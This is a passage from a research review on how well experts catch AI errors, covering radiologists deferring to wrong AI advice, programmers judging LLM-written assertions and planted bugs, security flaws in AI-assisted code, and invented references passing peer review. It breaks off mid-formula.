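| Share of correct decisions | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
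|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For cancerous cases, early-stage residents' accuracy dropped from 92% to 48% when the AI's risk estimate was too low, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same. After adjusting for the type of case, the researchers estimated that advanced residents' odds of following a wrong recommendation were about a tenth of those of early-stage residents (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30).

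Surprisingly, the fourth-year residents resisted wrong advice much better than the very experienced radiologists in the earlier study, most likely because the tasks differed. The residents read descriptions of the findings, in which wording typical of cancer appeared next to an implausibly low percentage, whereas the radiologists had to interpret the images. Some residents may also have looked things up, since they answered an unsupervised online form. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each group had only ten people, and the two groups differed in general experience as well as in the breast imaging rotation.

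### Noticing an error and acting on it

An overseer can miss an error, or notice that something is wrong and still go along with it. The residents' answers suggest that both happened. When the AI's estimate was wrong, they put the case in the correct BI-RADS group in 93 of 150 responses, but in 19.4% of those 93 they still recommended the next step that fitted the AI's wrong estimate. Their median trust in the estimates, rated on a five-point scale, also fell when the estimates were wrong, from 5 to 1 among advanced residents and from 4 to 3 among early-stage residents, so even the less experienced group seems to have sensed a problem.

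Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that trainees stay independent when describing a finding but defer to the AI when deciding what to do. As evidence, they report that only 4.3% of evaluations showed the reverse pattern, a wrong category with the right next step. That figure doesn't fit their own totals. The residents recommended the right next step in 101 of 150 responses, and at most 75 of those could also have had the right category, so at least 26 responses (17%) must have shown the reverse pattern. Some residents clearly recognised the finding and still followed the AI, but the study doesn't establish that treatment decisions are especially vulnerable to the AI's influence.

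*EduPanel*, the experiment on ratings of teaching videos, measured noticing and acting separately. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten criteria without help. They then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each criterion, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had planted wrong AI scores, 26 of which were clear enough to use as a test. The experts had been told that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

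If disagreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. In signal detection terms, this is a d' of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, which means the experts had some ability to tell wrong scores from correct ones but a strong tendency to accept the AI's scores. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

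The experts had already scored the video themselves, so leaving their score alone was usually the right way to reject bad advice. They revised their scores only 21% of the time on planted errors, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the planted score. That is about 4% of all their ratings on planted errors. The experts failed to notice more than half of the errors, yet almost none of the errors affected their final scores.

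A short formula shows why both measurements are necessary. Let u be the share of unnoticed errors that the overseer adopts and v the share of noticed errors that they adopt anyway. The share of errors that reach the final decision is then

(1 − H)u + Hv

Raising the catch rate H lowers this share only if v is smaller than u. Noticing more errors doesn't help if people still go along with them. In *EduPanel*, even perfect detection could have improved the final result by only about four percentage points, because so few errors got through. The final scores alone would have made the experts look far more perceptive than they were.

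The two failures also need different remedies. Someone who doesn't notice an error may need more knowledge, more time or a source to check, while someone who notices it but defers to the AI may need more authority to disagree, or a rule requiring them to write down their reasons. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that trainees hand over responsibility to the AI for reassurance, but they did not ask the residents about their motives.

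Experts can also make the opposite mistake and keep a wrong answer when the AI has the right one. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues offer one possible explanation, that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test it. If this is right, telling doctors to be more sceptical would lead them to accept fewer of the AI's errors but reject more of its correct answers.

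### Why experts give way

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It would explain why the experts in *EduPanel*, who had committed to a score beforehand, were rarely misled, while the radiologists who saw a suggestion with each image often were. These studies differ in too many other ways to prove the point, but a dermatology study offers more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues (2026) had nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnose skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, reports that people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own view deferred to it more, and that this was also true of physicians.

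Experts who form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can still miss errors. If their first answer is wrong and the AI agrees, the agreement can entrench the mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports this effect, called false confirmation, among pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. Agreement can also raise confidence without any new evidence. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe a study of ten residents who read mammograms alone and then with AI. The AI changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, and their final category in only 9.7%. When only their confidence changed, they attributed this to trust in the AI rather than to another look at the image 83.4% of the time.

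A good track record may lower vigilance. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which explained automation bias by how people allocate limited attention. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could have lowered participants' vigilance, but no group skipped them, so their contribution is unknown. Eye-tracking by Taib and colleagues gives the attention explanation some support. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on points in the image about 6% less often than they had without AI (0.44 against 0.47 times a second). Their sensitivity fell by almost half, so reduced looking probably explains only part of the loss.

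Relying on a system with a good record can also be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 95%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right with probability

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83

The expert should usually defer to the AI. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, as in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation gives 0.37, and the expert should usually keep their own answer. Deferring can therefore be a good habit with a reliable system but look like a failure in an experiment where the AI is often wrong. But an expert who always defers catches none of the AI's errors, so the policy that produces the most correct answers may provide no oversight. To catch errors, the expert needs some way to tell in which disagreements the AI is wrong.

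The evidence that time pressure explains these missed errors is mixed. Some earlier studies found that people rely on automation more when hurried, while others found that they rely on it less, according to *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). In *Stuck on Suggestions*, hurried pathology experts did not give up correct judgments more often, but the resulting errors were more serious. Time pressure even weakened false confirmation among pathologists, according to a summary of that research in *What's the Difference?* (2026). Giving experts more time may therefore do little to stop them from giving up correct judgments.

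Fluent text clearly influences laypeople. In Xu and colleagues' study, explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this as experts testing an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. This fits the results for the two groups of residents. But physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw language-model explanations before forming their own view. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

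However, people can be misled without fluent text. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw only a suggested category, and their accuracy fell further than in any of the language-model experiments. Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice when uncertain.

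Liu and colleagues report that people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI helps more with finding suspicious spots in an image than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked spot quickly, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The evidence is mixed on visual explanations, which highlight the part of an image behind the AI's answer. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, they reduced automation bias among six breast radiologists from 36.1% to about 17% of cases with deliberately wrong advice. But *AI Consilium* cites another study in which they did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased advice.

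### When errors are rare

Most of these experiments contain far more AI errors than a doctor would meet in practice. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and in half of the cases for the physicians who received flawed recommendations. Sánchez concludes that such studies show that experts are susceptible, but not how much harm occurs in routine work. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that current evaluations often fail to capture when AI is and isn't useful to clinicians.

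A high rate of wrong suggestions exaggerates the overall loss of accuracy. The very experienced radiologists were 36.8 percentage points less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. With 30% of suggestions wrong, that lowers accuracy across all cases by about 11 points, but with 1% wrong, it would lower it by about 0.4.

The experiments probably understate, however, the share of errors that experts miss in practice. Participants who see a wrong suggestion in every third case have more reason to be suspicious than experts who have seen hundreds of correct ones. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared how people responded to the same error when errors were rare and when they were common. The experiments could also overstate the share missed, since participants may be less careful when no patient can be harmed.

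Real errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones, because they tend to occur in cases that people find hard too. The false alarms in Taib and colleagues' study came from a real system, and the readers had wrongly called most of the same cases suspicious when working alone. The calculation above assumed that the expert and the AI make mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the expert disagrees with the AI less often when it is wrong, and so has fewer chances to catch an error.

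The best evidence from practice is a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two readings without AI. Cancers found between screenings, which would include many that the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). If readers in this trial overlooked some cancers because the AI had not marked them, there were too few to cancel out the benefit. However, the trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, which can be good even if the radiologists rarely correct the AI when it is wrong.

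## Does programming experience help people find faults in AI-written code?

An overseer can check code by running it, which isn't possible with a diagnosis or a news item. A test is a small program that gives the code an input and compares the output with the expected answer. It works equally well whoever runs it, so a beginner with good tests could in principle catch faults as reliably as an expert.

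But a test covers only what somebody thought to test. If a fault shows up on a share q of all possible inputs, the chance that k tests on randomly drawn inputs all miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − q)^k

A thousand random tests will miss a fault that affects one input in a thousand about 37% of the time. People rarely choose test inputs at random, though. An experienced tester may go straight to the cases that tend to break programs, such as an empty list or a repeated value, but someone who overlooked such a case when writing the code will probably overlook it again when writing the tests. A test's expected answer can also be wrong, for instance if an AI misunderstood the task and wrote both the code and the tests on that basis.

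If a change has passed its tests before a person reviews it, any remaining faults are ones the tests missed. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a poll of 34 practitioners and researchers who found syntax errors in AI-written code easy to diagnose but struggled with omitted edge cases and misunderstandings of the task. The essay *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that people who write code themselves fail if they don't understand it. A reviewer, however, can approve an AI-written change that has passed its tests without understanding it.

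### Judging what a program should do

Some researchers suggest that people review a short statement of what the code must do, instead of all the code. One such statement is an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the condition it states is false. The computer can check it every time the program runs, but a person still has to decide whether the assertion itself is right. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers do this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

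The researchers showed 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with a description and an assertion that an older OpenAI model had written. They asked participants to assume each function worked and to judge whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly. About half the assertions were wrong, meaning they would raise an error on at least one correct result.

Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and recognised 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their catch rate was therefore 0.49 and their false alarm rate 0.261, which gives

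d' = z(0.49) − z(0.261) ≈ −0.03 + 0.64 ≈ 0.6

The hypothetical novice in the 1,000-claim example had the same sensitivity. The calculation pools everyone's answers, so it may slightly understate a typical participant's sensitivity.

Kaufman and colleagues emphasise the gap between the two percentages and suggest that programmers may be biased towards accepting AI-written assertions. The gap does reflect a readiness to accept (the criterion c is about 0.3), but with a neutral criterion and the same sensitivity, participants would still have judged only about 62% of each kind correctly.

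Participants' confidence also did not distinguish good judgments from bad ones. It averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether or not the participant had judged it correctly. Time was slightly more informative. Participants who recognised a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97. The extra time may have helped them notice the problem, or they may have already noticed it and used the time to make sure.

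Explanations in plain English didn't help. Some assertions came with a comment that matched them exactly, and others with one that was too strict, too loose or wrong. Participants spent about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none, but were not significantly more accurate. Compared with exact comments, those that left out a requirement cut the odds of a correct judgment by about 42%. They also raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 compared with no comment, so an incomplete explanation can apparently make readers think they understand the code when they understand only the explanation.

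Expertise may not protect programmers from being influenced by AI-written comments. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) found in an experiment with 173 programmers that these comments affected how much AI-written code people adopted, regardless of their development expertise. However, people who adopt code have not necessarily missed a fault in it.

### A wrong assertion that almost everyone accepted

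The function that produced the largest gap, called `common`, takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. With clearer variable names, the wrong assertion requires that

`result == sorted([v for v in first if v in second and result.count(v) == 1])`

This goes through the first list and keeps each value that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result. It then sorts the kept values and checks that they equal the result. The exactly-once condition counts appearances in the result, where each value appears only once anyway, so it doesn't remove repeats that come from the first list, even though it looks like protection against them.

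Suppose the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list and drops the 2, then compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error because they differ.

Only 10% of participants recognised this assertion as wrong. Running it on the two examples in the function's description would not have revealed the fault, because the assertion holds for both. In one example, the second list contains the number 5 twice, but the fault appears only when the first list contains the repeat, so swapping the two lists would have exposed it.

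The correct assertion for `common`, which 92.3% accepted, also has a weakness. It checks only that the result is sorted, has no repeats and contains only values found in both lists, so a broken function that always returned an empty list would pass. The researchers counted an assertion as correct if it never rejected a right answer, and separately asked participants to rate how completely it described the function. An assertion has both a catch rate and a false alarm rate, and an overseer needs to judge both. Participants had some sense of completeness, but their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs that each correct assertion could detect.

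Kaufman and colleagues report results for five functions, chosen because the gap between the two percentages was especially large or small. The last column gives the sensitivity calculated from those percentages.

| Function | Wrong assertion recognised | Correct assertion accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| `common` | 10.0% | 92.3% | 0.1 |
| `has_close_elements` | 17.6% | 76.9% | −0.2 |
| `match_parens` | 82.4% | 18.2% | 0.0 |
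| `choose_num` | 60.0% | 61.1% | 0.5 |
| `any_int` | 75.0% | 82.4% | 1.6 |

Each percentage probably comes from only about a dozen people, so the individual figures are rough. Still, misplaced trust seems to be only part of the difficulty. For `match_parens`, participants rejected most assertions of both kinds and were no better at telling them apart than for `common`.

The function `has_close_elements` checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The paper discusses a wrong assertion for it that skips every pair of equal values to avoid comparing a number with itself. Like the assertion for `common`, this one fails only when a value repeats, as in [5, 5], where the distance between the two numbers is zero.

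The wrong assertion for `any_int` was easier to reject because it left out a stated requirement, that the inputs be whole numbers. A reader could find this by checking each part of the description against the assertion. Ten more programmers, who thought aloud while judging assertions for these five functions, often made this kind of comparison. They also used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, but in 14 of those 18 it served to confirm an earlier suspicion. Trying inputs only after becoming suspicious is little help with `common`, because each part of the description seems to have a counterpart in the assertion and nothing looks wrong until someone tries a repeated value.

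### Could the study have shown an effect of seniority?

Accuracy did not vary predictably with development experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of language models. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that programmers at every level might therefore benefit from help. But the study was poorly suited to detecting an advantage of seniority. Participants were 18 to 42 years old, with a mean age of 27.1, and a third were not professional developers. Most had between one and ten years of programming experience, so the sample can't show much about people who have reviewed code for twenty years.

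Each person's score was also imprecise. The analysis covered about 720 judgments, or a little over eight per participant. With so few judgments and an average accuracy of about 61%, each score has a standard error of roughly 17 percentage points. If programmers' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, a real correlation of 0.4 between experience and accuracy would appear as about 0.2, close to the smallest that a sample of 86 can distinguish from chance. The study is evidence against experience being decisive within this group, but it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

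The material may also have hidden an advantage of experience, because the functions were self-contained exercises and senior developers may be better at foreseeing how a change will affect the rest of a large system. Anyone who can read Python has most of the information needed to judge `common`, but must still think to try a repeated value.

### Repairing a fault that a test has found

Beginners can do very well once a test has shown that something is wrong. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a program in ordinary language and GPT-4o-mini wrote it. If the code passed a set of hidden tests, the system planted a small bug before showing the code to the student. One bug counted every negative number twice, and another reversed a comparison so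 that a list came out in the wrong order. Students also encountered natural bugs, where the model's original code failed the tests.

When students' first encounter was with a planted bug, they resolved it in their first response 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for natural bugs. These rates measure repair rather than detection, because students knew that a bug was present. The instructors had warned them that the code was likely to contain mistakes, and the platform displayed a failing test with an input that triggered the bug.

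The 89.9% figure is generous even as a measure of repair. Students could edit the code or send the AI a new request. A new request counted as a success if the AI's next answer was correct before the system planted another bug in it. This could happen without the student finding the first bug. Students who edited the code themselves succeeded in 92.2% of cases with planted bugs and 63.3% of those with natural ones.

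The system planted bugs only in code that already worked, so the student usually had very little to change. The median edit was 4 characters for planted bugs and 24 for natural ones, and many of the natural bugs came from an unclear or incomplete request. Pădurean and colleagues therefore warn against a causal comparison. The difference between the two kinds of bug doesn't mean that AI systems' own mistakes are inherently harder to repair than planted ones.

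The study had no experienced programmers, so it can't show how much they would have added. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared experience levels on debugging tasks. Novices solved more tasks with help from a language model, while programmers with at least five years' experience did somewhat better without it. That study was also about repair, so it doesn't show which group would have noticed the bugs unprompted.

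### Years, skill and familiarity with the code

Few studies directly compare junior and senior developers reviewing the same AI-written code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes close. Its 35 participants, who included students, academic staff and professional developers, wrote one small Java program themselves and another with a language model. For a third task, they read only the description and were later given a ready-made solution. The researchers planted four or five faults in each of the three programs and asked participants to find them without running the code.

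| Code being checked | Faults found | Share of flags that were wrong | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2.4% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 3.4% | 41.6 seconds |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants found more faults in familiar code, and a smaller share of their objections were mistaken, so familiarity made them better at telling faults from sound code, not just more willing to object. Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59.3% of the faults they found in their own programs and 34.3% of the faults they found in programs written with the model. A developer reviewing a change written entirely by an AI agent is in much the same position as the participants reading unseen code.

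Each additional year of professional programming was associated with about 5% more time per fault found, while each additional point of self-rated coding skill, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 37% less. The analysis included both measures at once, so the 5% figure compares people who rated themselves equally skilled. More experienced developers may judge their own skill by a stricter standard or read more carefully, so the figure doesn't mean that practice makes programmers worse. The two estimates suggest that years of employment are a poor substitute for measuring skill.

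Time per fault also combines speed with thoroughness. Someone who finds four faults in 160 seconds gets the same score as someone who finds only two of the four in 80 seconds. Oertel and colleagues don't report how the catch rate varied with experience. Participants also knew they were looking for planted faults, whereas a reviewer at work usually has to decide whether there is anything to look for.

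Reviewers may look longer at code they believe an AI wrote. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners with an average of seven years in industry. People wrote all the code, but some passages were labelled as written by an AI tool. Participants spent more time looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% more for complex code, but the lengths of their eye movements did not indicate closer inspection. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

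### Security flaws

Security flaws are a harder test of experience because a program can do everything its user asked and still be unsafe. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build a small web application with user accounts. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then scored each working program from 0 to 5.

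Developers with more general programming experience tended to write safer programs, but the correlation was only 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. Developers who reported security experience averaged 1.95 points, against 2.20 for those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a single security course was enough to count as experience. Gemini users averaged 2.07 points with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, against 1.81 for developers without AI, but those differences were not significant either.

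The study measured the safety of finished programs, so it can't separate catching an AI's mistakes from writing good code or making better requests. Some experienced developers said they had used their knowledge to check Gemini's output. One participant said they trusted the code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was unsafe. An earlier experiment with 47 people, summarised by Jost and colleagues, found that participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy an AI's output. They may have been better at spotting unsafe code, or only more suspicious of all the AI's output.

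One flaw remained in at least 93% of working programs in every group. The programs didn't check whether a logged-in user had intended a request, so another website could send requests in that user's name. Because the flaw is a missing check, no line of code looks wrong, and a reviewer has to know that the check should be there to notice the flaw.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers as they programmed with an AI, and only two caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw immediately that the AI's code took the current user's identity from the request, so anyone could change someone else's profile by altering the request. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns and learned about a type of attack they hadn't considered. The first developer needed knowledge to spot the problem, while the second needed only the habit of asking,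 though asking can reveal only problems that the AI is able to identify.

### Which faults experience exposes

Programming skill probably helps most with faults that are visible in the code itself, such as a reversed comparison or a loop that runs one step too far. Oertel and colleagues planted such faults, and participants who rated their skill higher found them faster. Human skill is also easiest to replace for these faults. Beginners in the classroom study could usually repair them after a test had failed. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the AI model Claude found all five such textbook errors every time it reviewed the code.

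The same study used planted faults that count as errors only under the conventions of a particular field. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when a plane had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although reaching either one should have been enough. A plane that makes many short flights could pass its cycle limit without triggering maintenance. The code runs and looks sensible, and a programmer with thirty years' experience outside aviation would have no reason to object. AI reviewers also had trouble with such faults, and their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The relevant expertise is in aviation, insurance or tax, and the people who have it may be unable to read the code. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) studies business users in that position who judge an AI's data analyses.

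General programming experience seems to help reviewers a little in noticing missing safeguards, and the evidence that security experience helps is weak. A list of standard safeguards might help more than either, because it would prompt reviewers to check whether each one is present.

There is no good evidence that experience helps people find overlooked cases like the one in `common`. Automatically testing many short lists would soon turn up one with a suitable repeat and show that the function and the assertion disagree. Someone would still have to decide which is wrong, but that takes much less knowledge than finding the case. Here the function returns [1], the assertion requires [1, 1], and the description rules out repeats, so the assertion is wrong.

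## Why do invented references get past expert reviewers?

By one estimate, thousands of invented references get through peer review every month, even though researchers from the field read each paper before a journal or conference accepts it. This suggests that lack of knowledge is not the main reason people accept fabrications, especially since anyone can look up a cited work without knowing its subject.

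### How many get through

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references by searching large databases for every title. They compared the share of titles they couldn't find with its level before language models came into wide use. They treat the increase as invented references, and did not judge each reference individually. By August 2025 the increase was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Their estimate of about 147,000 invented references for 2025 assumes that the August trend continued to the end of the year.

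Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another audit, which covered 2.5 million biomedical papers and appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), in 2023 one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

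Both audits found a steep rise, but their rates differ widely. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 works out at nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026, according to an interview with Topaz by 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. One likely reason is that the *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which invented works often lack. According to Practical Neurology, the team also estimated how many of its flags were right, but not how many fakes it missed. Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount by including some real but poorly indexed works.

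Even a careful checker can't always establish whether a cited work exists. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and journalists checked only the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 of these, about 1.6% of the whole sample, cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. They could not decide about another 13, partly because the references named regional journals in other languages.

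Existing safeguards stop only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The second figure excludes manuscripts that journals rejected, so journals filter out more invented references overall than it suggests.

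ArXiv's moderation stops 21.2% of invented references, but this may have little to do with moderators noticing fakes. They do not systematically audit reference lists, yet invented references were 4.5 times as common in the manuscripts they rejected as in those they accepted. Together, these figures imply that the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the invented ones. Moderators could produce that pattern by rejecting weak papers without reading the references.

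### One hundred fakes at a leading AI conference

The company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the invented references by their most obvious flaw.

| Kind of invented reference | Share | What could make a reader accept it |
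|---|---|---|
| Invented outright | 66% | The title suits the topic and the venue sounds right |
| Real and false details mixed | 27% | The authors, title or venue are familiar |
| Real identifier belonging to another paper | 4% | The link works |
| Unfinished template | 2% | Very little |
| Plausible title that matches no real work | 1% | It resembles a known researcher's work |

Ansari also reports that all 100 fake references combined several kinds of flaw, and treats this as the reason reviewers missed them. But the method required a main and a secondary category for each reference, so this result was guaranteed. One person did all the sorting, and the categories overlap. The table is more useful as a description of the fakes than as a measurement.

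One of the mixed references credits a 2020 article called "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" to Mario Paolone and eight co-authors, with a volume, issue and page range in a real journal, *IEEE Transactions on Power Systems*. The nine did write a paper together in 2020, but the title, publisher, volume, issue and page numbers are all wrong. A reviewer at a machine-learning conference probably wouldn't know the power systems literature well enough to object. A power engineer might recognise the names, remember that they published together that year, and be reassured. Either reviewer could expose the fabrication by checking the whole entry against the journal's contents.

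Reviewers had few chances to become suspicious of most of the affected papers, since 49 of the 53 contained only one or two fakes. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found a similar pattern at four supercomputing conferences. None of the papers from 2021 cited a non-existent title, but 13 of the 353 from 2025 did. Those 13 contained 38 such references in total, and most had only one or a few.

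### What reviewers do filter out

Studies of accepted papers can't show how often reviewers catch invented references, because they leave out rejected papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, came closer by also looking at submissions. They first searched 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences and confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They then ran the automatic part of their search on submissions whose authors had agreed to make them public.

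The software flagged at least one unmatched reference in 30.3% of the public submissions from February 2025, which fed into that year's ACL conference, and in 17.7% of the papers ACL published. The shares were 24.3% for the May submissions and 18.8% for the later EMNLP conference. Sakai and colleagues conclude that review filters out such papers to some extent.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only one in ten of the published papers that were flagged contained an invented reference. Many of the other flags came from errors in reading the PDF, and authors may have tidied their reference lists before publication. Papers with four or more flags are better evidence, since 77% of the published ones contained an invented reference. By the study's counts, such papers made up 1.3% of the public submissions in those two rounds but at most 0.7% of papers published in 2025. Papers with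 many fakes therefore seem less likely to get through, while those with one or two are harder to stop.

Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may have rejected those papers for other weaknesses. Fewer than one in five submissions was public, and the authors who opted in may not be typical.

Alison Johnston, a political scientist who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to pick out unusual references and then checks them by hand, which she did not do before 2025. Her knowledge of political economy presumably hadn't changed much in the meantime, which suggests that she catches the fakes because she now checks for them.

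### Failing to know and failing to look

Two of the NeurIPS references suggest that reviewers can miss a fake because they never looked at it, rather than for lack of knowledge. One of them names its author as "Firstname Lastname" and promises a web address or identifier "to be updated". Anyone who read that line would see that something was wrong, whether or not they knew the field. (Authors could have added some references after the reviewers had finished, a possibility that a study of final versions can't rule out.)

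*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 reviewers, and 23 of them (76.7%) said they did not check references thoroughly, including 18 who only skimmed them. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. People also tend to overstate their diligence in surveys. Among respondents who used AI, 86.7% said they always verified a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool, yet 41.5% of all authors surveyed admitted copying reference entries from the internet without checking them.

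In the same survey, 24 of the 30 reviewers (80%) had never suspected a submission of containing fake references. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because many reviewers have probably seen few submissions that contain them. Xu and colleagues found an invalid reference in 1.61% of the 2025 papers at eight AI and security conferences. At that rate, 72% of reviewers who had each read 20 papers would never have come across an invalid reference, though the rate among submissions may well be higher.

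Reviewers can also have good reason not to look up references. Suppose each paper has 50 references, each reference takes two minutes to look up, and one paper in a hundred contains a fake. Checking every reference would take 100 minutes per paper, or about 170 hours for each paper found to contain one. Reviewers who spend those hours on the papers' methods may well catch more serious errors.

Spot checks are cheaper but unreliable when there is only one fake. If four reviewers each look up five of the 50 references at random, the chance that all of them miss it is

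(1 − 5/50)⁴ ≈ 0.66

Reviewers would do better to divide the list, with 12 or 13 references each, or to have software check it first. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with more authors had a lower rate of invented references. This might be partly because more people check the list, but small teams may also rely more on AI.

People may also assume that checking references is someone else's job. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for accurate references and only 3.2% held reviewers responsible. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. ThePrint also reports that 98.4% of the papers flagged in the *Lancet* audit remained uncorrected. Even people who notice a suspicious reference may not report it. In the survey, 44.4% said they would ignore one in a published paper or check it privately.

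A search result is not enough to show that a reference is real. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 paper on attacking chatbots, which another paper had already cited. In the NeurIPS sample, some identifiers led to real papers with different titles and authors, so a reviewer who only clicked the link could become more confident in the fake reference. The reliable check is to find the work where it was supposedly published and compare all the details.

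### When knowing the field helps

Specialists sometimes catch a fake because they don't recognise it, but that is useful evidence only if they would recognise nearly every real work. Let p be the share of references that are invented and r the share of real references that a reader would recognise. If nobody mistakes an invented work for one they know, the chance that an unfamiliar reference is fake is

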